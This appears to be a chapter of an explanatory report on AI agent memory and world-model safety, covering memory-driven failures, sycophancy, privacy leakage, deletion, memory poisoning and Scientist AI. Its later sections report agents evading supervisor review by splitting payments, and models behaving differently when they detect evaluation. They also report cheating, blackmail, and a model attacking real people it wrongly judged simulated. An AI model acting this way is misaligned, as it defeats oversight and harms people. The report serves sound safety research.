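Memories can also cause harm when nobody designed them to tempt the system. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that had processed two authorised emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other offering a colleague £25,000. Its memory condensed these offers into a severance range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which nobody had approved.

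The researchers tested eight memory designs on simulated work at a medical practice and a university office, and on real emails from the energy company Enron. In the simulated offices, designs that searched widely through old records eventually caused failures on 30% to 50% of the test requests. With a design that favoured recent records, the failure rate mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Failures usually still rose as stored material grew when the order of the past work was shuffled, so the amount of material seems to matter more than its sequence. The researchers had picked requests that caused trouble in a pilot, so these are not everyday failure rates. Randomly chosen requests failed less often but showed the same trend.

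Even unrelated memories had an effect. In another test, agents with access to a developer's files had to carry out 20 tasks without revealing passwords. As the researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes, failures became more common in all seven combinations of model and software. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase. No agent warned that its actions were unsafe.

Stored personality traits can also affect unrelated tasks. An agent that remembers a user's impatience with restaurant bookings might cut short a safety check on a database. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 105 scenarios and eight models in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. Traits such as impatience or a taste for risk worsened the agents' tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. The researchers had repeatedly refined the scenarios as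 a stress test, so rates should be lower in ordinary use.

### Flattery and false beliefs

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them when it shouldn't. A personal profile gives the model more to agree with. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, during which they made an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice about personal disputes and measured how often the models found no fault with the user.

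Adding a memory profile drawn from the student's chats raised this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Llama became more agreeable when given the full conversations, and even when given invented ones that involved no real user, so some of the effect comes from simply having a long context.

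In a larger experiment at Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated these causes more carefully. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users and counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or doubt. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

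A profile of somebody else barely changed the rate, so the effect depends on the profile matching the user. A long conversation about science and coding lowered the rate by 1.5 points. When that conversation came between the profile and the message, the rate was only 2.4 points above the level with no added context. A builder could therefore leave the profile out when a user asks for a factual check but still use it to choose a restaurant. The users were invented and the profiles complete, so a real memory with gaps and errors may have a different effect.

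Repeated agreement may do the most harm when a user already holds a false belief. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages between chatbots and 19 people whose conversations showed delusional beliefs. People influenced the chatbots strongly but briefly, while the chatbots' influence on people lasted longer. The strongest influence was from the chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones. A transcript can therefore keep a false belief going, and a stored summary could plausibly carry it into a new chat. But the study used records of real conversations and didn't compare chatbots with memory on and off, so it can't show how much persistent memory adds to the effect.

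### Whether inspection, good habits and better models are enough

Inspecting a readable memory and deleting bad rules works well when the bad rules are easy to recognise. A reviewer would notice "Always refund customers who complain", but 50 accurate records of refunds and ratings could teach the system the same habit. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how far the stored memory has moved from a trusted record of the facts. That should catch a summary that has become inaccurate, but it would miss the refund records because they match the facts.

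Inspectors also have to find everything the system has stored. Liu and colleagues found that agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, kept what they learned in notes, logs, code, skill files and a file describing their own character. Columbia Journalism Review reports on research showing that chatbot users have less control over what the system stores than companies promise.

Good habits can accumulate too. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own character files. The researchers then gave one rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. Successful attacks fell from 35 to 24 out of 120, and no model did worse. The agents had probably learned caution from the site, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts were about safety. The test was small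 and used only one file, but it supports Herd's view that learning can improve or worsen alignment.

There is more evidence that better models resist bad memories than that better prompts would solve the problem. Reminders reduced the average harm in both shortcut experiments, but most of the unsafe responses remained. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.1 each showed little or no effect from bad memories in at least one test. But capability alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible of the models Shao and colleagues tested, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro took the harmful shortcut in all ten medical cases. Developers have since released stronger models, so a builder shouldn't assume that these rates apply to them, or that the problem has gone away.

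### Comparing the same system with memory on and off

Plotting failures over time can give a misleading picture of memory's effect. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on one Enron employee's mailbox, failures accumulated both with memory and without it. The emails themselves were becoming more sensitive as the company approached collapse, so the researchers kept the test requests fixed and changed only the memory.

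The flood insurer could do the same by saving copies of its assistant's memory after 200, 1,000 and 5,000 conversations. It would then run the same test requests with each copy and with memory switched off, keeping the model version and settings the same. The copies have to be read-only, because otherwise the assistant could learn from one test and behave differently in the next.

The test set should include requests the assistant should refuse, a claimant who is wrong about her policy, and a payment that needs a person's approval. It should also include ordinary claims, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass the safety tests, and because the insurer needs to know whether memory still makes the assistant more useful.

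Al-Tawaha and colleagues count a failure as caused by memory if the response is unsafe with memory, the matching response without memory is safe, and the unsafe content appears in what the system retrieved. The last condition works better for a wrong severance figure than for a loss of caution, which may not come from any particular sentence. To investigate a loss of caution, the insurer can add a run with neutral notes of the same length as the memory. If the neutral notes cause just as many failures, the problem is the amount of text, and a shorter memory may solve it.

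The sudden collapse at round 60 shows why a monthly test is not enough. The insurer should also test the system before switching to a newly consolidated memory and after unusual events, such as a high rating for a payment that broke the rules.

### How many test runs are needed

Small increases in a low failure rate are easy to miss. Suppose the assistant releases money without approval in 1% of test runs with memory off, and the insurer wants to know if memory raises this to 3%. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two rates. A standard approximation for the number of runs needed in each condition is

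n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real increase of this size. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.03,

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 765

The insurer therefore needs 765 runs with memory on and 765 with it off. It should expect about 23 failures in the first group and 8 in the second.

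| Failure rate without memory | Failure rate with memory | Runs needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | About 7,700 |
| 1% | 3% | 765 |
| 1% | 5% | About 280 |
| 1% | 20% | About 40 |

Al-Tawaha and colleagues used 40 requests for each memory size, which is enough to find very large effects. But if the true failure rate is 3%, a test of 40 independent runs has a 30% chance of finding no failures.

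Testing several memory sizes takes more runs, because each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. With four sizes, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach nearly 20%. Keeping it at 5% requires a stricter threshold for each comparison, which raises the number of runs per condition from 765 to about 1,090. The runs should also use many different requests. Repeating 40 requests 19 times each gives 760 runs, but they mostly show how the assistant handles those 40 requests.

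Scoring mistakes can matter even more. The language model that Al-Tawaha and colleagues used as a judge agreed with people about 91% of the time. If the insurer's judge catches every real failure but also flags 5% of safe responses, the measured rates become 5.95% and 7.85%, and the insurer needs about 2,800 runs per condition to tell them apart. Having a person review every flagged response would bring the number back to 765. For an action such as releasing money, the insurer can check whether the payment tool ran instead of using a judge.

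### Finding the memory responsible

When a test fails, the log should show which memory entries the system retrieved. *DriftGuard* (2026), which studies how incorrect or planted memories divert agents, argues that an entry's content doesn't reveal whether it caused the agent's behaviour. Removing the entry and running the request again is more reliable than reading it.

Suppose the assistant retrieved six notes, one of which reads "Claimant was delighted with same-day payment", and released money without approval in 12 of 20 reruns. If it never does so in 20 reruns with that note removed, the note is very likely part of the cause. If removing any single note makes no difference, two or more notes may have the same effect, so the insurer should also try removing them in groups.

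Changing a request can show whether an agent lacks knowledge or is following a stored pattern. In an example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory linked Tuesdays with doubling a total. The researchers then mentioned Tuesday but asked for the total without doubling. The agent recognised that the right answer was 61 but still answered 122. Teaching it more arithmetic would not have helped, because the mistake came from its memory.

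Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the request and the retrieved entries to detect likely failures before the model responds. It caught 97% of memory-caused failures in the medical test and 98% in the university test, but its other scores imply that about half or more of its alarms were false. That is too many to justify blocking every flagged request. The system could instead answer those requests without memory or pass them to a person.

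### Rolling back and testing again

Deleting the note may not remove its effects. If the assistant wrote it on 12 May and a background process used it in a summary on 20 May, the assistant can continue the habit because of the summary. The insurer needs a record of which entries were derived from which, or a copy of the whole memory saved before 12 May. Shao and colleagues recommend logging every change an agent makes to itself, marking the versions that passed safety tests, and practising restoring one of them.

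Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested what happens when a rollback is incomplete. An agent began with a written description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam changed the description to favour quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories under it, and then restored the original description while leaving the memories in place. On a seven-point scale of decisiveness, the agent scored 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the rollback. The share of the change that remained was

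(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The experiment used five tasks and one family of models, so 68% is not a general figure. The memories also came from users who had asked for speed and few caveats, and an agent that remembers such requests is supposed to follow them. The result still shows that restoring the visible instructions isn't enough if memory formed under the old ones remains.

Restoring the whole memory also removes everything useful added after 12 May, such as a claimant's new address. The insurer can recover much of this by adding the facts again from the original records, leaving out the lessons until someone has tested them. It also has to deal separately with any money the assistant has already paid, because a rollback changes only what the assistant will do next.

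The insurer should then repeat the full set of tests, with the failed request added. These tests should include the ordinary claims, because the deleted notes may have helped the assistant handle some of them correctly.

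## Protecting stored memory from leaks and tampering

A rollback can't take back a private detail that the assistant has already revealed. It also doesn't help until someone notices that an entry is false, and by then the entry may have affected many sessions. A stateless system would have lost both the private detail and the false statement when the session ended.

Suppose the claimant with the flooded kitchen mentions in March that she has asthma and can't sleep in a damp house. The insurer needs to know this to approve a hotel, but the assistant shouldn't mention it when booking the builder's visit, because he only needs to know when he can start work. Under the standard researchers call contextual integrity, information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) points out that people normally reveal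 different things in different relationships, and that using a single assistant for everything blurs these boundaries.

Users may not know what an assistant has stored. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. About 28% contained what the study counted as personal data under European law, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites research showing that people share health details freely with chatbots and only partly understand what ChatGPT remembers.

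### How often details surface in the wrong place

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models the memories of ten invented people, averaging 147 personal details each. The models wrote messages for each person in about 45 situations. For example, a message to a financial adviser should include the person's income but not their high blood pressure. GPT-5 labelled the details from the viewpoints of people with three different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers scored only the details that received the same label from all three viewpoints.

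| Model | Private details leaked at least once | Necessary details included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

In these figures, a detail counts as leaked if it appeared in any message where it didn't belong, and each model wrote every message five times. The figures therefore don't mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages leaked something. With one attempt per message, GPT-5's figure rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. If a detail has a chance p of appearing in each message, its chance of appearing at least once in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A risk of 0.2% per message therefore grows to 33% over 200 messages.

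Telling the models to protect privacy didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing. Training may work better. *It Takes Two* (2026) used the same benchmark to test a small model with 4 billion weights. After 48 tasks, the model had leaked about 26% of the private details without special training and less than 5% with it. In simulated office work, *CI-Work* found privacy violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9%, and more useful agents often had higher rates.

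An irrelevant memory can also affect the user's own conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a set of memories and a question about an unrelated part of the user's life. An irrelevant memory affected the median model's answers in 53% of the 200 cases, with rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. The researchers searched for difficult cases and counted a failure if any of three answers was bad, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower.

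Stored entries can together reveal a secret that none of them contains alone. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to note an appointment date and later mentions a booking code. In another session, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Together, these records reveal where and when the user is attending counselling.

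Yang and colleagues tested six memory systems on 288 such cases, each followed by an ordinary task that didn't require the secret. In 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, a small model using these memories revealed the whole secret in at least two of three answers, even though it was told not to volunteer private facts. The rate was 22.9% when the model read the full history instead. A filter that checks entries one at a time could miss these leaks, because each entry looks harmless on its own.

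### Following one health detail

Deleting the March conversation would not remove the claimant's asthma from the insurer's system if the assistant has already used it elsewhere.

| Where the detail is | Example | What full removal requires |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | "I have asthma and can't sleep here" | Delete the message, any replies that repeat it, its search entry and the backups |
| Summary | "Claimant has asthma, hotel approved" | Rewrite the summary from the remaining messages |
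| Profile | "Health: respiratory condition" | Delete the entry, or rebuild it without the old summary |
| Learned rule | "Offer a hotel early if the claimant has breathing problems" | Rewrite the rule from other people's cases, or delete it if it depends on hers |
| Weights | A model fine-tuned on her conversation | Restore a version from before that training, or retrain without her data |

The rule may be harmless if it comes from hundreds of claims, but it could identify her if she is the only claimant with asthma. Data is hardest to remove from the model's weights. Researchers are developing machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training data, but an insurer can avoid the problem by keeping health details out of the training data.

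Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how much deleted information survives in summaries and notes. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations, had a language model write memories from them, and then deleted the original messages. Someone with all the files could still recover 70 of the secrets. Encrypting each item separately and destroying the keys to the deleted messages still left 67 recoverable, because the model had copied information from those messages into its notes.

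Their system, Linera, makes the encryption key for each note depend on the keys to everything the model saw when it wrote that note. Destroying the key to one message makes all the notes derived from it unreadable, even in old backups. This left none of the 71 secrets recoverable. Linera can't help if the user repeated the secret in another message, or if someone copied it out of the system before the deletion.

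This method also destroys notes that merely had the deleted message in their context. If a note draws on f messages and users delete a random share p of all messages, the chance of losing the note is

1 − (1 − p)ᶠ

If each message has a 1% chance of being deleted, the chance of losing at least one source message is about 4% for a note based on four messages and 63% for one based on 100. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 3.8% of the notes written from four messages at a time, but 73% of the memories written from whole sessions and earlier summaries. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages restored the quality of the answers but required more model calls.

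Even after every copy of a secret is gone, other records may reveal it. A hotel bill, a request for an air purifier and a pharmacy receipt might together suggest that the claimant has asthma. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built 456 secrets with this kind of supporting evidence, then deleted the messages that stated each secret and everything derived from those messages. Models given the remaining evidence could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets. When a model chose ten more messages to delete for each secret, the figure fell to between 39% and 76%.

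These rates are high partly because the researchers deliberately created several ways to infer each secret. The assistants' own searches found much less of the evidence, so an assistant that can no longer answer a question may still have the answer in its stored memory.

Asking an assistant in conversation to forget something is especially unreliable. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems on 135 such requests. To pass, a system had to forget the detail, resist attempts to extract it and keep unrelated memories. No system passed on more than 1.5% of requests. Some had no way to delete anything and stored the request like any other message. LangMem sometimes deleted too much, including a street address that no request had mentioned.

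### What companies offer and what the law requires

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) compares the deletion controls in three products. ChatGPT lets users delete whole conversations and individual memories, but not a single message within a conversation. OpenAI warns that removing a piece of information may require deleting the chats that mention it. Microsoft's Copilot also lets users delete conversations and saved facts, and Gemini lets them delete individual prompts.

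Ohrimenko showed information surviving deletion in all three. Copilot mentioned a fact after the user had removed it from saved memories, because the old chat still contained it. Gemini's later replies still revealed the user's city after the user had deleted the messages that named it. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often deletion fails. Developers using Anthropic's memory store for agents can also redact text from its earlier versions.

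The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to erase personal data without undue delay in certain circumstances, such as when they no longer need the data or when the person withdraws the consent the organisation relied on. UK law gives people the same right to erasure. There are exceptions, including one for data needed in legal claims, so the insurer could probably keep the medical reason for the hotel payment while the claim is open.

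The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so the claimant's summary and profile entry are personal data, like her original message. The GDPR also sets stricter conditions for using health data. The law is less settled on how far the duty to erase extends to a model's weights.

### How a false statement becomes a stored fact

An assistant often reads web pages, emails and documents from people it has no particular reason to trust. Suppose a builder's estimate states, by mistake or dishonestly, that the insurer has waived the claimant's £500 excess. When the assistant reads the estimate, it can see that the statement comes from the builder. If it stores only "Excess waived", it loses the source and may later treat the note as if it came from the insurer's own records.

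Security researchers call this kind of deliberate tampering memory poisoning. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated unsafe behaviour and a long-term loss of reliability among the effects.

The delay makes the cause hard to find. In May the claimant asks for her final payment, and the assistant retrieves the note and pays her £500 too much. The transcript of that session contains only an ordinary request. The estimate arrived two months earlier, and a background process may since have merged the note with others. Later summaries may also have repeated the estimate, which would make one unsupported statement look like several sources that agree.

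Encryption and digital signatures can reveal when someone has altered a stored entry directly. Linera, for example, also detects changes to the record of an entry's sources. But these methods cannot detect a false statement that the assistant saved in the normal way, because nobody altered the entry afterwards. Recording sources and limiting who may write to memory can reduce the risk of saving false statements, and a check before payment can stop a false entry from costing money.

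### Storing less and keeping purposes apart

The simplest protection is to store less. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid random codes in old chats and tried to extract them. With Gemma 3 12B, storing only key personal facts instead of full messages cut the extraction rate from 73% to 29%. The model's accuracy on questions about the user fell only from 57% to 52%.

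This probably overstates the protection for health details. A summary is likely to omit a random code but keep asthma, which looks like a key fact. The insurer could instead store "Needs dry accommodation", which is enough to choose a hotel and doesn't name the illness. But if a later decision depends on the diagnosis, the claimant would have to explain it again.

The system should also keep each user's memories in a separate store, so that a search for one claimant can't return another's details. This prevents agents from learning directly from other people's cases, although staff can give the agents general rules. The system can also separate one user's memories by purpose. Ireri recommends a separate memory for each project, as in ChatGPT and Claude. But an allergy mentioned in one project may then be missing when the assistant books a restaurant in another.

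Filtering memories before they reach the model involves a similar trade-off. Pulipaka and colleagues raised the minimum similarity score for a memory to enter the context. At the strictest setting, the average rate of irrelevant intrusions fell from 50% to zero, but the failure rate on tasks that needed memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having another language model select the memories was a better compromise. It cut intrusions from 50% to 31% and raised the failure rate only from 19% to 27%.

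### Controlling and tracing what gets written

Each entry should record who made the statement, as well as its date and original message or document. "The builder's estimate of 20 March states that the excess is waived" is much safer than "Excess waived", though it takes up a little more of the context window and the assistant may have to check the original before using it.

To support deletion, the system also has to record everything the model read when it wrote each entry. Ohrimenko points out that if every reply has the previous exchange in its context, fully deleting one message means deleting everything that came after it. Giving the model only the relevant messages reduces how much has to be deleted, but the model may then miss connections between conversations.

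The builder should also restrict who can write to each store. Anthropic's system can make a company-wide store read-only while letting agents write to individual users' stores, so a false statement in one claimant's file can't change the rules for everyone. This slows learning, because a useful lesson from one agent has to wait for an authorised person to add it to the shared store.

An audit log helps investigators find the session that wrote a false entry and check what else that session stored. They can then restore the affected notes from earlier versions. But a log can preserve details that a user wants removed. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 copied the text of a deleted memory into its history. The insurer could erase the text from the log and keep only the date and author of each change, but investigators would then know less about what went wrong.

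### Expiry dates and confirmation

An expiry date limits how long a private detail can leak and how long a false one can do harm. The note about the hotel could expire when the claim closes, unless the insurer has a legal reason to keep it. Expiry has to delete the entry and any copies derived from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that many systems only lower the ranking of old memories, so the right search can still find them. Expiry also removes facts that are still true, such as an allergy, so the system should ask the user whether to renew them.

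The system should check a memory against a reliable record or with a person before taking a serious action based on it. The assistant shouldn't pay the extra £500 until it finds the waiver in the policy database or a claims handler approves it. This check can prevent the loss even if every earlier protection has failed.

Having people confirm requests takes time, and they may approve them without reading if there are too many. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 requests a day and each check takes two minutes. Checking only the 20 that involve payments would take 40 minutes, while checking them all would take more than 33 hours. The assistant should also ask the claimant before sending a health detail to anyone outside the insurer, because the insurer can't delete the recipient's copy.

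## Judging what a world model does to safety

Checking a stored fact can stop the insurer from making a payment based on a false note, but it doesn't show what an action will lead to. A world model can forecast the result, which can help a person decide whether to let an agent act. The same forecast can also help the agent find more effective ways to reach a bad goal.

### Seeing further ahead with a bad goal

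Suppose the insurer tells its assistant to minimise the average number of days that claims stay open. Paying a valid claim normally takes 30 days. Asking for one more document adds 10 days, so an assistant that looks only at the next step won't ask. An assistant that can forecast the whole claim may find that half the claimants would give up if asked, which would close their claims on day 14. The average would fall to 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 40 = 27 days, so the assistant asks everyone for the document. The goal was badly specified from the start, but it did little harm until the assistant could predict that people would give up.

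Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with an accurate world model can work out a good policy for any well-defined objective without more experience. Improving the model therefore doesn't improve the objective.

People with harmful aims could benefit too. Tran argues that credible weapons simulation has required test facilities and years of expertise, and that a general world model could reduce the need for both. She adds that the hard part of attacking a power station or factory is often understanding it well enough to cause a particular kind of damage. These are forecasts about future models. In today's models, objects still pass through barriers, which would mislead a weapons designer as much as a car maker. Tran expects real tests to remain necessary.

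### When the model includes the overseers

The insurer's staff are part of the assistant's environment. If a supervisor reviews every payment above £5,000, the assistant may learn that two payments of £3,000 go through faster than one of £6,000. It can start avoiding review because this closes claims sooner, without any separate aim of deceiving the supervisor.

An agent's world model may also come to include the agent's own situation, such as whether it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's new model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which summarises AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure doesn't show that the model concluded it was being tested, that it behaved differently as a result,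 or that it considers this as often in ordinary work.

Noticing a test matters most if it changes what the model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic has published little about the size or direction of this effect for Mythos 5.2. Some evidence suggests that other models behave better when they think they are being tested. Tran describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of cases when it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% when it believed it was in an evaluation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one test environment, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the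 previous version, Fable 5.1. Peralice spent only a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative.

OpenAI found the opposite when it compared six models in a safety test and in similar real coding work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test. They mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 24% of the real ones. Their beliefs about what the test measured seemed to matter more than whether they noticed it was a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, compared with 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, but the result supports the warning in OpenAI's *How we measure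 alignment* that test awareness can make misbehaviour look rarer or more common than it is.

A model can also be wrong about its situation. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the scenario (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that these people were simulated. Better knowledge of its situation might have prevented some attacks, but probably not all, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

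### Scientist AI, a predictor with no stake in the outcome

The same ability to predict could prevent the insurer's problem. Before the assistant asks everyone for another document, a reviewer could use a world model to estimate how many people with valid claims would give up. But the estimate is useful only if the system reports what it actually predicts, and a system trained to close claims quickly may have learned to report a lower number.

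The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025 to avoid this problem. It would predict what happens in the world, including what agents do, without having goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal safety argument for a three-stage design.

In the first stage, software separates facts from claims. If a builder's email states that a wall is dry, the software records as a fact that the builder wrote this. Whether the wall is dry is a separate claim, and the system has to estimate whether it is true. A direct moisture reading can be recorded as a fact. Separating facts from claims should let the system learn from human writing by explaining why people wrote it, without imitating their goals.

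In the second stage, a trained predictor Q estimates the probability of a statement, given the context. Its estimate is meant to match what ideal Bayesian reasoning would give from the same data and starting assumptions. Q can make the estimate directly or use a second component that proposes intermediate statements, such as "the reading came from the wrong wall". Q estimates the probability of each of these, and people can read the resulting chain of reasoning.

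In the third stage, ordinary code decides what to do with the prediction, and a guardrail checks it first. For a harm H that people have defined, the guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it:

Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold)

Here logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The guardrail withholds the answer if Δ reaches a limit α. With α = 0.69, it blocks any answer that would at least double the odds of harm. For example, if telling a builder to remove a wall raises the chance of a ceiling collapse from 0.1% to 0.3%, Δ is about 1.1, so the guardrail blocks the advice. Advice that raises the chance from 40% to 50% has a Δ of only 0.41, so it would pass even though it adds far more risk. α therefore has to suit the situation. A separate limit applies to the total risk from everything the system releases.

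The main safety feature of the Scientist AI predictor is that training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Suppose a system predicts that a bank will fail, customers read the prediction and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Training that counted this as a success would encourage predictions that make themselves come true. The Scientist AI predictor instead trains on a fixed dataset. Later events can be added to the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

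Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The paper groups predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. It does not measure either quantity, and it acknowledges that the training condition is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

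The project is still at an early stage. The 2026 paper gives requirements for separating facts from claims but no finished algorithm. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio leads the research, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the paper proposes experiments to test them. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate core components at scale.

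### Can a predictor stay without goals once it chooses actions?

Even if the predictor has no goals, a system that uses it to choose actions does. Suppose a program uses the predictor to estimate how long claims will stay open after each of 1,000 possible actions, then takes the action with the shortest predicted time. It will still request the extra document from everyone. The bad goal is in the program, and a better predictor helps the program achieve it. The search will also favour actions whose results the predictor gets wrong, as the Doom policy did.

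Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to the predictor and explicitly exclude agents built on top of it, as well as honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. The guardrail can make such an agent safer, but only against the harms people have set it to check for. If the insurer defines harm as physical injury, the guardrail will allow the request for the extra document.

Even publishing a forecast can involve a choice. If a system announces a 5% chance that the bank will fail, customers may stay calm and the risk may remain 5%. If it announces 90%, they may rush to withdraw their money and make that figure accurate too. Since both forecasts could prove accurate, the system needs another basis for choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues propose that the surrounding code choose by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. This is sensible,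 but it requires people to give the system a goal at that point.

Commercial practice could also undermine the design. The training rule forbids developers from choosing between versions of the predictor by how well each performed after release. A company that tries two versions on customers and keeps the one with better ratings would break this rule. Many software companies improve their products this way and would have to give it up.

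*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI that filters prompts for a more powerful agent can't reliably block every harmful one. It also questions the need for the untrusted agent if the Scientist AI is as capable and costs about the same to run. Even if a filter can't block every harmful prompt, one that catches most of them could still be useful. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes combining the predictor with partly independent controls. For example, if an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor can estimate the consequences and other checks can verify the patch. This seems more realistic than relying on the predictor alone.

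### Guaranteed safe AI

The guaranteed safe AI programme, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, aims for stronger evidence. It combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines unacceptable outcomes and the maximum probability allowed for them. The verifier tries to prove that, according to the world model, the AI system's plan stays within this limit.

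Suppose the delivery robot from earlier has to pass an open lift shaft several times a day. The world model puts the robot's chance of falling at no more than 0.01% per pass, and the specification allows at most 0.1% per day. If a day's plan has 10 passes, the verifier adds up the risks, gets 0.1% and issues a certificate. If the plan has 12, the sum is 0.12%, so the verifier refuses. The robot may carry out only certified plans. The verifier doesn't need to analyse how the AI system found a plan, so it can be much simpler than the system it checks.

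Building a suitable world model is much harder. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". It also lists more limited approaches, such as turning part of what a system has learned into verified code or assembling systems from small verified parts.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model and build a simpler symbolic version of it for the verifier. A proof about the symbolic version applies to the full model only if someone has bounded the difference between them. The paper cites earlier work that measured this difference and argues that combining learning with verification is feasible, but the complete system does not yet exist.

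### What a certificate leaves out

A proof about a world model applies to the real world only as far as the model is right. Suppose the verifier certifies a daily risk of 0.1%, but there is a 2% chance that the model is wrong in a way that makes the real risk 30%. Perhaps the floor near the shaft is more slippery than the model assumes. The total risk is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 30% = 0.098% + 0.6% ≈ 0.7%

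This is seven times the certified figure, and about 86% of it comes from the possible error in the model.

| Certified risk | Chance that the model is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.70% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 0.61% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.40% |
| 0.1% | 0.33% | 0.20% |

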